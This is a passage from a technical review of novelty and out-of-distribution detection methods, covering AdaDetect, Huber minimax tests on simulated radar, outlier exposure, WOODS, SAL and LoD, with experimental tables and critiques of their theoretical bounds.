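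Blanchard and colleagues also ranked the five methods on each data set. On average, the hybrid ranked best at π = 10% and π = 20%, the unlabeled-data method at π = 50%, and the density threshold at π = 0. At π = 10%, the hybrid ranked statistically significantly better than the unlabeled-data method, but not significantly better than the density threshold. At π = 20%, no two methods differed significantly.

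The averages combine opposite effects on individual data sets. At π = 10%, the uniform points raise the AUROC on the heart data from 0.593 to 0.776, close to the 0.793 of the density threshold. On the ionosphere data they lower it from 0.618 to 0.488, because they bring back the assumption that failed there.

### How AdaDetect learns from the batch it tests

With a ranking, the user still has to choose a threshold. *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdaDetect, which chooses which items in a batch to flag and limits the false discovery rate. Bates and colleagues had already done this with conformal p-values, but they trained the score on reference data alone, while AdaDetect also uses the batch.

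Training a classifier to separate the reference sample from the batch would be risky. The classifier might memorize individual batch items and give even the nominal ones high scores, while new reference points would score low. AdaDetect prevents this by hiding part of the reference sample among the batch:

1. Split the reference sample into k training points and ℓ comparison points.
2. Mix the comparison points with the m batch items, and train a classifier to tell this mixture from the training points.
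3. Give each batch item a conformal p-value by comparing its score with those of the ℓ comparison points.
4. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

The classifier's training does not distinguish comparison points from the other points in the mixture, so any memorization affects them and nominal batch items alike. Exchanging a nominal item with a comparison point leaves the trained score unchanged, so the nominal item's score is equally likely to take any rank among the ℓ + 1 scores.

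The limit on false discoveries follows from these ranks. Suppose that K items are flagged whenever a particular nominal item is among them. The procedure flags this item only if its p-value is at most αK/m, which happens with probability at most αK/m. When it is flagged, the item adds 1/K to the share of false flags. Its average contribution is therefore at most α/m, and the m0 nominal items together contribute at most αm0/m. The argument still needs a proof that K does not depend on the item's own rank once the pooled scores are known.

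With 900 nominal items in a batch of 1,000 and α = 10%, the false discovery rate is at most 9%. This bound holds for any classifier and any sample size, as long as no scores tie and the reference points and nominal batch items are exchangeable given the novelties, meaning that every reordering of them is equally probable.

Exchangeable measurements need not be independent. Suppose the pharmacist's scale adds the same unknown error to every pill weighed on a given day. A test based on the exact distribution of A's weights could flag the whole shipment. Comparing the shipment with genuine pills weighed on the same day cancels the error. Marandon and colleagues simulated this kind of dependence with correlated normal measurements and a target of 20%. When the correlation was high, a test based on the exact nominal distribution far exceeded the target. A version of AdaDetect with a fixed score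 stayed within the target at every correlation and found more novelties.

If a batch of 1,000 items contains 100 novelties, hiding 1,000 reference points in it lowers the proportion π of novelties in the classifier's training mixture from 10% to 5%. The best ranking stays the same, but the factor 1/π in the error bound doubles.

### Six data sets and a star catalog

Marandon and colleagues tested AdaDetect on six data sets with 4,000 training points, 1,000 comparison points and batches of 1,000 items, of which 10% were novel. They set α to 10% and averaged the results over 100 runs. The table shows the percentage of novelties each method found. The isolation forest row is a one-class detector trained only on nominal data, and the other rows are versions of AdaDetect.

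| Score | Shuttle | Credit card | KDDCup99 | Mammography | Musk | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 45 | 39 | 56 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kernel densities | 44 | 12 | 11 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 85 | 68 | 66 | 43 | 40 | 52 |
| Random forest | 99 | 85 | 99 | 48 | 4 | 3 |
| Neural network | 76 | 80 | 52 | 47 | 11 | 1 |

Every method kept the average share of false flags at or below 10%, but detection rates ranged from zero to 99%, so a detector can meet the guarantee without being useful. Kernel densities, which had worked well for Blanchard and colleagues, detected almost nothing on the musk data, which has 166 features, or on MNIST, where the task was to find handwritten nines among fours.

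A convolutional network, a classifier designed for images, found 93% of the nines, while a one-class detector built on the same kind of network found 3%. The improvement therefore came mainly from learning with the unlabeled nines.

The support vector machine had the highest detection rate in the table on musk and MNIST, which is better than the theory suggests. Marandon and colleagues proved that minimizing its usual loss function without restrictions yields a yes-or-no decision instead of a ranking, and they recommend a different loss. The proof describes an ideal classifier with unlimited data, so it may be a poor guide to how standard software performs on 6,000 points.

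The astronomical application used the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, with 92,658 stars of constant brightness as nominal data and 483 variable stars as novelties. Each star has four measurements of its light in different color bands, and the two groups have similar values. In batches of 100 stars, half of them variable, AdaDetect with a random forest detected more variable stars than the other methods, and clearly more than a score based on distance from the average nominal star. Because half of each batch was nominal, setting α = 5% guaranteed a false discovery rate of at most 2.5%, and the measured rate agreed with this limit.

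AdaDetect's results depend on how the reference sample is split, so a researcher could try several splits and report the best. Marandon and colleagues cite a remedy by Bashari and others, who treat the results of many splits as e-values and combine them.

### The effect of a wrong novelty share

AdaDetect does not require the value of π, but the loss-subtraction method of Le and colleagues requires both π and a few labeled novelties. Le and colleagues tested their method on 26 data sets whose true share of novelties was between 1% and 40%, and always assumed a share of 20%. They labeled 5% of the training data, which often included only a handful of novelties.

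On optdigits, with 3% novelties, the best version reached an AUROC of 0.997, while methods that learn only from nominal and unlabeled data reached at most 0.80. On SpamBase, with 40% novelties, the corresponding scores were 0.94 and 0.93. The comparison does not show whether the subtraction caused the gains, because the competing methods had no labeled novelties.

By default, the unlabeled data supplied only a tenth of the estimated loss on nominal data, and labeled nominal examples supplied the rest. Raising the unlabeled share to nine tenths rarely helped, and with squared loss it lowered the AUROC on InternetAds from 0.76 to 0.62.

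Le and colleagues then varied the assumed share. The next table gives the AUROC for the squared loss.

| Data set (true share) | True share assumed | 10% assumed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (3%) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Yelp (5%) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| InternetAds (19%) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Satellite (32%) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

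When novelties are rare, assuming their correct share gives worse results than greatly overestimating it. This is probably because the assumed share sets the weight of the labeled novelties in training. With the correct weight of 3%, a classifier can achieve a low average loss even if it detects them poorly. AUROC counts both classes equally, so a higher weight for novelties suits it better. In a deep-learning version tested on handwritten digits with 1% novelties, even an assumed share of 99% gave a higher AUROC than the true share (0.77 against 0.67 with logistic loss).

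The error bounds that Le and colleagues proved assume the correct share π. The experiments do not contradict these bounds, which concern the average loss and not AUROC. But the experiments mean that a precise estimate of π, which can be hard to obtain, may not be worth the effort if the user only wants a good ranking. An accurate estimate still matters for calculating how many flagged items are false positives.

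### Class labels as substitutes for real novelties

In all these experiments on tabular data, the researchers knew every item's correct label and could choose π. Researchers can use such experiments to test predictions like the fall to chance at π = 0 or the limit on false discoveries, and to compare methods fairly on the same data.

These experiments provide less evidence about novelties that arise on their own. Randomly dividing a labeled data set ensures that nominal data follow the same distribution in the reference and unlabeled samples. In practice, the reference sample is often older or comes from another instrument, and a classifier may flag the resulting differences. Marandon and colleagues list such differences among the limitations of their method. Because random division removes these differences, the experiments cannot show how often they cause false flags.

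The novel class is also usually an established category with many similar members. In the ionosphere data it makes up 64% of all points and is novel only because the researchers chose to treat it that way. Real novelties may be of many different kinds, with only a few examples of each, which gives a classifier much less to learn from.

The novelty share is often unrealistic too. Frauds make up 0.17% of the credit card data but 10% of each batch in the AdaDetect experiment. At the natural rate, a batch of 1,000 transactions would contain one or two frauds. With 1,000 comparison points, no p-value can be below 1/1,001, so at α = 10% the procedure must flag at least ten transactions or none, and would almost always flag none. With 10,000 comparison points it could flag a single fraud, but the classifier would have to learn to recognize fraud from one or two cases among 11,000 points. Marandon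 and colleagues acknowledge that simpler one-class detectors may do better when novelties are very rare, and suggest using cross-validation to choose between the two types.

### Minimax tests on simulated radar images

Huber's test requires the densities of both hypotheses, which are rarely available for data like credit card transactions. In radar, a physical simulation can supply them. Fauß and colleagues used minimax tests to detect buried objects, such as unexploded ordnance, in simulated signals from a vehicle-mounted ground-penetrating radar. The US Army Research Laboratory's software simulated the signals with realistic physics, but the study did not test the method on field measurements.

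The simulated area had a rough surface and nine metal or plastic targets, six of them buried 3 cm deep. The test classified each pixel of the radar image by the strength of its echo, either as clutter, meaning echoes from the ground (P0), or as a target (P1). To estimate P0, the researchers fitted a Rayleigh distribution, a standard model for the strength of random echoes, to a training image with only clutter. To estimate P1, they fitted a mixture of normal distributions to a training image with only targets.

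They built two robust tests. The first used density bands. They repeatedly resampled the training data, estimated the density each time, and took the highest and lowest estimates at each echo strength. The bands were wide near the peak of the clutter distribution and very narrow in its tail. The second test used Huber's contamination model with ε = 40%. At this ε, the neighborhoods around the clutter and target distributions are disjoint only if the total variation distance between the distributions exceeds 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so ε can be this large only when clutter and targets are easy to tell apart.

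Some of the ground in the test area differed in roughness from the ground in the training images. The researchers set all tests to roughly the same detection rate. The ordinary likelihood ratio test mistook many moderately strong ground echoes for targets. Both robust tests raised visibly fewer false alarms, and the contamination test raised the fewest. The density bands reflected only the uncertainty within the training data, whereas the contamination model also allowed for conditions absent from that data.

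This evidence is qualitative, since the study compares the tests by inspecting images of a single scene and reports no false alarm rates. Huber's guarantee also may not apply to the patches, because a change in roughness alters the whole distribution of echoes. The new distribution lies in the 40% neighborhood only if its density is at least 60% of the fitted density at every echo strength.

The contamination test also became less sensitive. The areas it marked around two of the buried metal targets were visibly smaller than those marked by the other tests, so it could miss these targets in slightly worse conditions. Fauß and colleagues deliberately chose a large ε and advise against using a larger one. They suggest combining the two kinds of model in future work, by first finding the least favorable distributions near the training data and then allowing for contamination around those.

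## Image experiments with constrained training on unlabeled mixtures

Kernel density estimates detected none of the novel handwritten digits in the AdaDetect experiments, and photographs are even harder. For images, researchers usually train a neural network, often the same one that classifies the nominal images. Such a classifier computes a number called a logit for each of K classes, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest detector flags an image when its highest class probability is low.

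### Outlier exposure and the density ratio

Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, improves this detector with a separate set of outliers, meaning images known to belong to none of the classes. Training minimizes

(classification loss on nominal images) + λ × (average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ log p̂(y)),

where p̂(y) is the predicted probability of class y and the sum runs over all classes. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K, so training teaches it to be unsure about outliers.

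Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what several such methods would learn from unlimited data. A binary classifier that separates nominal images from an equal number of outliers learns

q(x) = p0(x) / [p0(x) + pout(x)],

where pout is the density of the outliers. Since q falls as pout/p0 rises, this classifier ranks images by a likelihood ratio. A classifier with an extra class for outliers produces the same ranking if the score is the probability of that class.

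Outlier exposure learns something slightly different. A fraction q(x) of the training images that look like x have class labels, and the rest have the uniform target. The best prediction is a weighted average of the two, and its highest value is

q(x) × [c(x) − 1/K] + 1/K,

where c(x) is the probability of the likeliest class if x is nominal. The score therefore mixes the density ratio with the classifier's confidence. With 100 classes, an image with q = 0.9 that could equally well belong to two classes scores 45%. An image with q = 0.6 and an obvious class scores 60%, so it passes as more nominal although its density ratio points the other way.

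In practice, the main methods that train with outliers performed similarly. Their average FPR95s over five combinations of data sets were between 18% and 20%, compared with 61% for a plain classifier. The results depended more on whether the test novelties resembled the training outliers. The next table gives the FPR95, in percent, with CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) as nominal data and the photo collection OpenImages as outliers.

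| Detector | New OpenImages photographs | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 80.80 | 75.50 | 80.55 |
| Outlier exposure | 1.28 | 47.36 | 84.64 |
| Separate binary classifier | 0.02 | 14.28 | 96.50 |

Flagging at random gives an FPR95 of 95%. The binary classifier estimates the density ratio well for the outliers it trained with and detects them almost perfectly, but it does slightly worse than random on CIFAR-10, presumably because CIFAR-10 photographs look more like CIFAR-100 than like OpenImages.

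### The constrained objective of WOODS

Deployed classifiers receive the novelties that matter, but mixed with nominal images and without labels. Katz-Samuels and colleagues designed WOODS, short for "Wild OOD detection sans-Supervision", to learn from this mixture. Katz-Samuels and colleagues minimize the share of wild images that the detector accepts as nominal, under two constraints:

- The detector flags at most a share α of the labeled nominal images.
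- The classification loss on those images is at most τ.

The objective and the limit on false alarms together form Blanchard and colleagues' rule of choosing the detector that flags the most unlabeled points at a given false alarm rate. The limit on classification loss is new, and it is needed because the detector and classifier share a network, so changes that help detection could ruin classification. In the experiments, this limit, τ, was twice the classifier's loss before the additional training.

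The detector's score is the energy

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_j(x)),

where f_j(x) is the logit of class j. WOODS accepts images with negative energy and flags those with positive energy. Suppose there are three classes. Logits of 5, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 98.7% and an energy of −5.01. Subtracting 6 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy to 0.99, so WOODS would flag the image. The network can thus mark an image as novel without changing its opinion about the class, whereas outlier exposure has to flatten the class probabilities. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that an earlier way of training energies with outliers leads, in the ideal case, to the same ranking as the binary classifier.

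Katz-Samuels and colleagues motivate the score by treating energy as a proxy for the negative log density of the data. Ordinary classifier training does not justify this, because adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes the energy but not the classification loss. The network has to learn from the wild data where the energy should be high.

### A smooth loss and the 1/π bound

The share of accepted images changes in jumps, so gradient methods cannot minimize it directly. WOODS replaces it with a sigmoid, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. Each wild image adds an acceptance penalty of 1/(1 + exp(wE)) to the objective, and each nominal image adds a flagging penalty of 1/(1 + exp(−wE)) to the false alarm constraint, where training also adjusts the slope w. (The published formula has the opposite signs, which amounts to the same thing only if w is negative.)

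An accepted image has an acceptance penalty of at least ½, so the miss rate is at most twice the average penalty on novelties. By the same argument, limiting the average flagging penalty to 5% still allows a false alarm rate of up to 10%.

The two penalties for an image always add up to 1. If a0 is the average flagging penalty on nominal images and a1 the average acceptance penalty on novelties, then

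average penalty on wild images = π × a1 + (1 − π)(1 − a0).

Solving for a1 requires dividing by π, as it did when Blanchard and colleagues counted flagged points. Katz-Samuels and colleagues used this to extend the 1/π theorem to the sigmoid loss with two nominal classes. They bound the excess of a1 over its best possible value by a constant times (e_n + e_m)/π, where e_n and e_m are error terms for the nominal and wild samples. The bound holds if some network achieves the best a1 while satisfying the classification limit and meeting the false alarm limit exactly.

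The error terms depend on how well the available networks can fit random labels. Large networks can fit them perfectly, and then the terms do not shrink with more data. Katz-Samuels and colleagues argue that their training restrains the network by penalizing large weights and starting from a trained classifier with a small learning rate. They also conjecture that the classification task itself restrains it. These are reasons to expect reasonable behavior, but the theorem still gives no numerical guarantee for the networks in the experiments.

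### The augmented Lagrangian loop

A common way to handle a constraint is to add it to the loss with a fixed weight, which the user has to guess. WOODS adjusts the weight during training. Let u be the amount by which the average flagging penalty exceeds α. The augmented Lagrangian method adds λu + βu²/2 to the loss, so the effective weight on false alarms is λ + βu. If this weight would be negative, the added term becomes a constant and exerts no pressure. The classification constraint has its own λ and β. Training then repeats these steps:

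1. Draw 128 nominal and 128 wild images, and adjust the network slightly to reduce the wild penalty plus the two constraint terms. Continue with new batches until the end of the epoch, a fixed number of such steps.
2. Calculate u for all nominal training images. Raise λ if the network violates the constraint, and lower it if there is room to spare.
3. If u exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, multiply β by a factor such as 1.1 or 1.5.

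The classical method minimizes the whole loss before each change of λ. WOODS only approximates this minimization with small batches, and training a neural network is not guaranteed to reach the minimum. In the run that Katz-Samuels and colleagues plotted, the false alarm constraint still settled within the tolerance.

### Huber's mixture without Huber's test

Katz-Samuels and colleagues cite Huber's 1964 paper on estimating a location parameter for their model of how wild data is composed. *LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Medix* (2025) also use the name "Huber contamination model". These papers take the mixture model from Huber, not the clipped likelihood ratio test. They allow π to be as high as 1, whereas no robust test can withstand an ε of one half or more.

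The sigmoid approximates a count. It also caps how much a single image can add to the loss, which is a little like clipping, but its bounds do not come from a least favorable pair.

### CIFAR-100 with one novelty in ten

Katz-Samuels and colleagues used half of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images as labeled nominal data and the other half for the wild mixture. In the main experiment, 10% of the wild images came from the same data set as the test novelties. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for three of the five novelty data sets and the average over all five. Every method below the first two rows was trained on the same wild mixture. Outlier exposure and energy training treated every image in it as an outlier.

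| Method | SVHN | Textures | Places365 (scenes) | Average of five | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, nominal data only | 85.82 | 79.41 | 80.56 | 72.12 | 75.96 |
| Mahalanobis distance, nominal data only | 57.52 | 39.39 | 88.83 | 59.63 | 75.96 |
| Outlier exposure | 1.57 | 27.89 | 60.24 | 18.89 | 71.65 |
| Energy training | 1.47 | 37.26 | 54.67 | 19.72 | 73.46 |
| WOODS | 0.52 | 17.92 | 37.90 | 11.53 | 74.79 |
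| WOODS variant | 0.12 | 9.12 | 29.58 | 7.80 | 75.22 |

The paper emphasizes that WOODS beats the best detector that doesn't use wild data, a method that measures distances from the class averages, by 48 percentage points. Most of this gain comes from the wild data, since outlier exposure beats the same detector by 41 points using the same mixture. The constrained method adds the remaining seven.

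Outlier exposure still works when nine tenths of its "outliers" are nominal because the ratio of wild to nominal density ranks images in the same order as the clean likelihood ratio r. But its score also depends on how clearly an image belongs to one class, and contamination makes this dependence more harmful. Suppose nominal and wild images have equal weight in training. With pure outliers, an image with r = 20 and an obvious class would ideally get a confidence score of 6%, while a clearly nominal image that fits two classes equally well would get 50%. When only 10% of the wild images are novel, both get about 26% or 27%, so the detector can hardly distinguish them. Outlier exposure also lowers confidence on ordinary images, which may explain why its classification accuracy fell the most.

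The WOODS variant replaces the energy with the output of a small additional network attached to the last internal layer of the classifier. The variant has the lowest FPR95, but its average AUROC of 0.974 is practically the same as that of WOODS. Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect the variant to do worse than WOODS on unfamiliar novelties, because the energy is a reasonable score even before training on wild data, while the additional network starts out guessing randomly.

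### What happens as novelties become rarer

To vary π, the researchers took the novelties from 300K Random Images, a diverse subset of a large web collection. The next table gives the FPR95 on unseen images from the same source.

| Novelty share π | Outlier exposure | Energy training | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.29 | 43.42 | 45.61 |
| 50% | 53.70 | 48.12 | 45.00 |
| 20% | 65.40 | 56.07 | 49.87 |
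| 10% | 72.18 | 64.24 | 55.51 |
| 5% | 75.33 | 66.91 | 62.48 |

WOODS has no advantage when the unlabeled data are all outliers. It leads when nominal images are mixed in, and at π = 5% it is 13 points better than outlier exposure. All three methods get worse as π falls from 100% to 5%, but much less steeply than the theoretical upper bound, whose factor 1/π rises twentyfold.

The simulation is also easier than real deployment, because it draws a fresh novelty with probability π for each place in a batch instead of reusing a fixed wild sample. If an epoch is one pass through the nominal training images, 50 epochs at π = 5% involve about 60,000 draws from roughly 200,000 different novelties. A real sample of 25,000 wild images with the same π would contain only 1,250 novelties, which the network could memorize.

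The 55.51% here is far above the 11.53% in the main experiment, although both use a π of 10% and wild novelties that match the test novelties. Unlike house numbers, random photographs have no obvious feature in common, and some may closely resemble nominal images.

### Matched and unmatched novelties

The same networks, trained on wild data with random images, were also tested on the five other novelty data sets. On SVHN, WOODS at π = 10% had an FPR95 of 71.67%, compared with 0.52% when the wild data contained SVHN images. The next table compares the averages over the five data sets.

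| Nominal data | Energy score without wild data | WOODS, other novelties in wild data | WOODS, test novelties in wild data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.87 | 9.64 | 3.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.12 | 54.31 | 11.53 |

Unmatched novelties are clearly better than none. They provide most of the benefit for CIFAR-10 but less than a third of it for CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100, the distance-based detector, which uses no wild data, averages 59.63%. That is only five points worse than WOODS, and on SVHN the detector is 14 points better than WOODS.

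The very low error rates are therefore evidence about the case where future novelties come from the same source as those already in the wild data. That is plausible for a camera that keeps recording the same unfamiliar animals, but not for a kind of input that has never occurred before.

### What nominal data cannot determine

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether an algorithm can learn to detect novelties from nominal data alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's performance approaches that of the best detector in a given class as the sample grows, at a common rate for all distributions under consideration.

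Their central argument concerns the unknown novelty share π, which in the pill example is the share of pills from producer B. If all pills are A's, accepting every pill causes no errors, and if all are B's, flagging every pill causes none. If half are B's, the best rule errs on 20% of pills. A learner who has seen only A's pills cannot adapt to the share of B's. For any fixed rule, the overall error changes linearly with π, from the false alarm rate at π = 0 to the miss rate at π = 1. To match the best rule at both ends, a fixed rule would need zero error at every π, which is impossible because even the best rule errs on 20% of pills when half are B's. Detection is therefore not learnable in this sense when nominal and novel data overlap.

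Switching to AUROC, which does not depend on π, does not solve the problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility theorems for AUROC. A learner with only nominal data must choose one ranking, but different novelties can require different rankings.

Even without overlap, detection is not learnable in general for detector classes of finite VC dimension, because one cannot tell from a finite sample where nominal data end and novelties begin. The positive results need further restrictions. For example, if only finitely many nominal distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single detector in the class does nearly as well as possible on both the nominal data and every novelty distribution considered. Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm should be expected to work universally.

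Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic than the earlier work. They use a looser definition of learnability, in which the required sample size may vary with the distributions. They disproved a conjecture of the earlier work by showing that lack of overlap between nominal and novel data is not enough even under this definition, but they found that a known minimum distance between the two is enough. The detector accepts every point within that distance of a reference point. It never accepts a novelty, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as the reference sample grows. Smooth densities can take the place of the minimum distance. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favorable properties like these.

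The success of WOODS on matched novelties is consistent with these theorems, because the wild data supply the information that nominal data lack. The theorems do apply to novelties absent from the wild data. Any success there depends on some regularity, such as a gap between the classes or a resemblance between these novelties and those in the wild data.

### Tuning on known outliers

WOODS does not need labeled novelties for training, but the experiments used them to choose settings. Katz-Samuels and colleagues set aside 30% of the available novelties and used them, together with nominal images, to select the factor for β and the speed at which λ changes. They also tuned the weight λ of outlier exposure and energy training, so those methods benefited too. But a user with only wild data could not tune this way, and might get worse results than those in the tables.

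As an alternative that needs no labels, they propose choosing among the candidate networks and thresholds by applying the rule of Blanchard and colleagues to held-out nominal and wild images. The reported results do not use this method.

The factor 1/π limits its precision. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of nominal images and misses 11.5% of novelties, and the wild validation set contains 10,000 images with π = 10%. The detector accepts about 86.7% of them, with a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. Dividing by π turns this into 3.4 points of uncertainty about the miss rate. That is enough to notice a poor setting, but not always to choose between two good ones. (Comparing networks on the same images reduces the noise somewhat.)

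### WOODS in 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to improve on WOODS. Geng and colleagues argue that labeled nominal images dominate the joint training, so the network tends to classify novelties as nominal too. LoD and Medix keep the mixture model but filter the wild data before training the detector.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) reports a less favorable test, using photographs of apple leaves in five classes, four diseased and one healthy. The wild data contained 1,505 leaf images and 1,600 unrelated photographs, so π was about 52%. None of the test novelties came from the same source as the unrelated photographs. The table gives the FPR95 in percent.

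| Detector | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no outliers | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Independent output for each class, no outliers | 90.4 | 66.0 | 74.5 |
| WOODS | 85.8 | 59.7 | 84.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 |
| Energy training | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 |
| Extra class for outliers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The last three detectors trained on the 1,600 photographs as clean, labeled outliers, while WOODS received them unlabeled and mixed with leaf images. Differences in the results therefore reflect the labels as well as the methods. But on flowers, WOODS also performed worse than a detector that used no outliers.

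The extra class, outlier exposure and energy training all used the same labeled outliers, although Shah regards the extra class as an upper bound because it requires them. In theory, the extra class and energy training should rank images identically, so the large gap between them must come from how the networks learned. The network with the extra class restarted from general image features, while the other two continued from a finished leaf classifier. Apple leaves are also such a narrow category that anything else may be easy to recognize.

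WOODS was the hardest method to train. In early runs, the β of the false alarm constraint rose above 20, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energies of nominal images rose from −8 toward 0. Shah stabilized the training by changing λ a hundred times more slowly, raising α from 5% to 10%, and capping β at 5. The rise in energy is puzzling because a heavier penalty on false alarms should lower nominal energies. One possible explanation is a sign problem, since using the published signs of the sigmoid with a positive slope would raise them.

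An independent researcher ran this small study on a single computer with limited tuning, so it does not establish that WOODS is inferior in general. But the settings that failed were close to the original ones, with the same α and the lowest of the three speeds of change for λ that Katz-Samuels and colleagues had tried.

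## Image experiments with filtering before training

When 90% of the wild images are nominal, a network that trains on all of them as examples of novelty trains mostly on images that are not novel. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that networks overfit more when training does not distinguish among the images in such a mixture. A filter first selects the wild images that look most likely to be novel, called candidates, and the detector then trains with only these as examples of novelty.

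### How SAL selects candidates

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, introduced SAL, short for "Separate And Learn". Its filter works with gradients. The gradient of an image's loss lists how much the loss would change if each weight of the network changed slightly. SAL proceeds as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labeled nominal images and average their gradients. The average is the reference gradient.
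2. Calculate the gradient of each wild image as if the predicted class were its true label, and subtract the reference gradient. The results are the rows of the gradient matrix.
3. Find the matrix's top singular vector v, the direction in which the squared projections of all rows have the largest sum.
4. Score each wild image by the square of its projection onto v.
5. Select the images that score above a threshold T, for example the value that 95% of labeled nominal images stay below.
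6. Train a second classifier to separate the labeled nominal images from the candidates.

The gradients are informative because they depend on the classifier's confidence. In a softmax classifier, every gradient is a linear function of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. If the probabilities are 98%, 1% and 1%, this difference has a length of 0.02. If they are 50%, 30% and 20%, it is 25 times as long. Images classified with low confidence therefore tend to have large gradients, but a novelty that is assigned to a nominal class with high confidence has a small one.

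In the experiments, Du and colleagues used only the gradients of the penultimate layer and ran steps 1 to 4 separately for each predicted class. The second classifier starts from the trained network, adds one linear layer and continues to learn the nominal classes.

### An example with two weights

Suppose the network has only two weights, so each gradient is a point in a plane. After the reference gradient is subtracted, the gradients of eight nominal wild images lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), two at each point, and those of two novelties both lie at (3, 4). The squared projections of the nominal gradients add up to 4 in every direction. The sum for the novelties is largest in the direction (0.6, 0.8), where it is 50, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The nominal images score 0.36 or 0.64 and the novelties score 25, so any threshold between 0.64 and 25 separates them.

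A different kind of novelty, at (−1.6, 1.2), would score zero because it lies at a right angle to v. The filter would miss it, even though it is twice as far from the origin as any nominal image. Projecting onto more than one singular vector to catch such novelties can make detection worse. When Du and colleagues averaged the scores over six vectors, the final detector's FPR95 on one data set rose from 5.73% to 7.78%.

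They also simulated data with three normally distributed nominal classes in a plane. The wild sample had 9,000 nominal points and 1,000 novelties, which formed either a distant ring or a single distant cluster. Of the points that SAL selected, 8.4% were nominal when the novelties formed a ring and 6.4% when they formed a cluster.

### The error theorems for SAL

The main theorem bounds the share of nominal wild images that the filter selects and the share of novelties that it misses. It requires the following conditions:

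- The weights stay within a bounded region, and the gradients change smoothly with them.
- Some classifier has a low average loss R on nominal data.
- For every classifier that fits the nominal data well, the average gradient of the wild data differs from that of the nominal data by more than some amount ζ.
- Both samples are large compared with the number of weights.

With enough data, the average score of nominal wild images is at most 8βR, where β measures how fast the gradients can change. The share that scores above T is at most this average divided by T, so the filter selects a fraction of at most 8βR/T of the nominal images.

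For novelties, let A be the average score and M the highest possible score. If a share e of them scores at most T, then A is at most eT + (1 − e)M, which gives

e ≤ (1 − A/M) / (1 − T/M).

The published bound has A where it should apparently have A/M, so its main term is zero whenever A exceeds 1. With M = 100, A = 25 and T = 1, the corrected bound allows the filter to miss up to 76% of novelties.

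The experiments also suggest that the published condition is too weak. Du and colleagues report that the main term is zero if ζ exceeds about √π and R is negligible. For CIFAR-100 with half the wild images novel, they measured a ζ of 2.49, well above the required 0.71, yet the filter missed 20% of the novelties. The published bound also includes sampling errors, so this result does not strictly contradict it. These errors grow as √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n the number of labeled images. With 2.2 million weights and 25,000 images, √(d/n) is about 9, so the theorem gives no numerical guarantee for such a network.

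For a given kind of novelty, the lower limit on A shrinks in proportion to π, even though Du and colleagues write it as a constant divided by π. The constant is roughly ζ², and ζ itself depends on π because the average wild gradient differs from the nominal one by π times the difference between novel and nominal gradients.

A further theorem bounds the final detector's errors, which approach the lowest possible level if the filter's errors are small and both samples are large. The bound weights nominal images among the candidates by (1 − π)/π, because even a small fraction of the nominal images can outnumber the novelties when π is small.

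### LoD labels every wild image as novel

Geng and colleagues designed LoD ("loss-difference OOD detection") to avoid choosing a threshold. LoD labels all wild images as an extra class and trains a classifier on them and the labeled nominal images. The extra-class label is correct for novelties but wrong for nominal wild images, whose loss stays higher because it conflicts with the labels of similar nominal images. LoD averages each wild image's loss over the whole training run, splits the averages into two clusters with K-means, and selects the images in the low-loss cluster. It then trains a second classifier as SAL does.

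This filter is itself trained on the whole mixture. If the nominal and wild samples have equal weight, the ideal probability of the extra class is pX/(pX + p0), which rises with the likelihood ratio. At π = 10%, an image that could only be nominal gets a probability of 47% and a loss of 0.75. An image with a likelihood ratio of 20 gets 74% and a loss of 0.30, and one that could only be novel has a loss of zero. In the ideal case, LoD therefore ranks the wild images by the same ratio as Blanchard and colleagues' method, then splits the ranking in two and trains again.

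At π = 10%, 90% of the labels in the extra class are wrong. Geng and colleagues compensate by putting three labeled images in each training batch for every wild one, so that only 22.5% of all labels are wrong. Raising the ratio of labeled to wild images from 1:6 to 3:1 lowered the FPR95 on Places365 from 10.50% to 3.34%. They attribute the improvement to labeled images outnumbering wild ones in each batch. However, their published loss averages the two groups separately, so both have the same weight regardless of their size.

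The guarantee is weaker than SAL's. It applies to a linear classifier of two normally distributed classes in the early phase of training, when networks tend to fit correct labels before they memorize wrong ones. It assumes that every label is wrong with the same probability, below one half, whereas in LoD only wild images have wrong labels. It gives a lower bound on the difference between the average losses of the two groups, but does not bound the number of images that end up in the wrong cluster.

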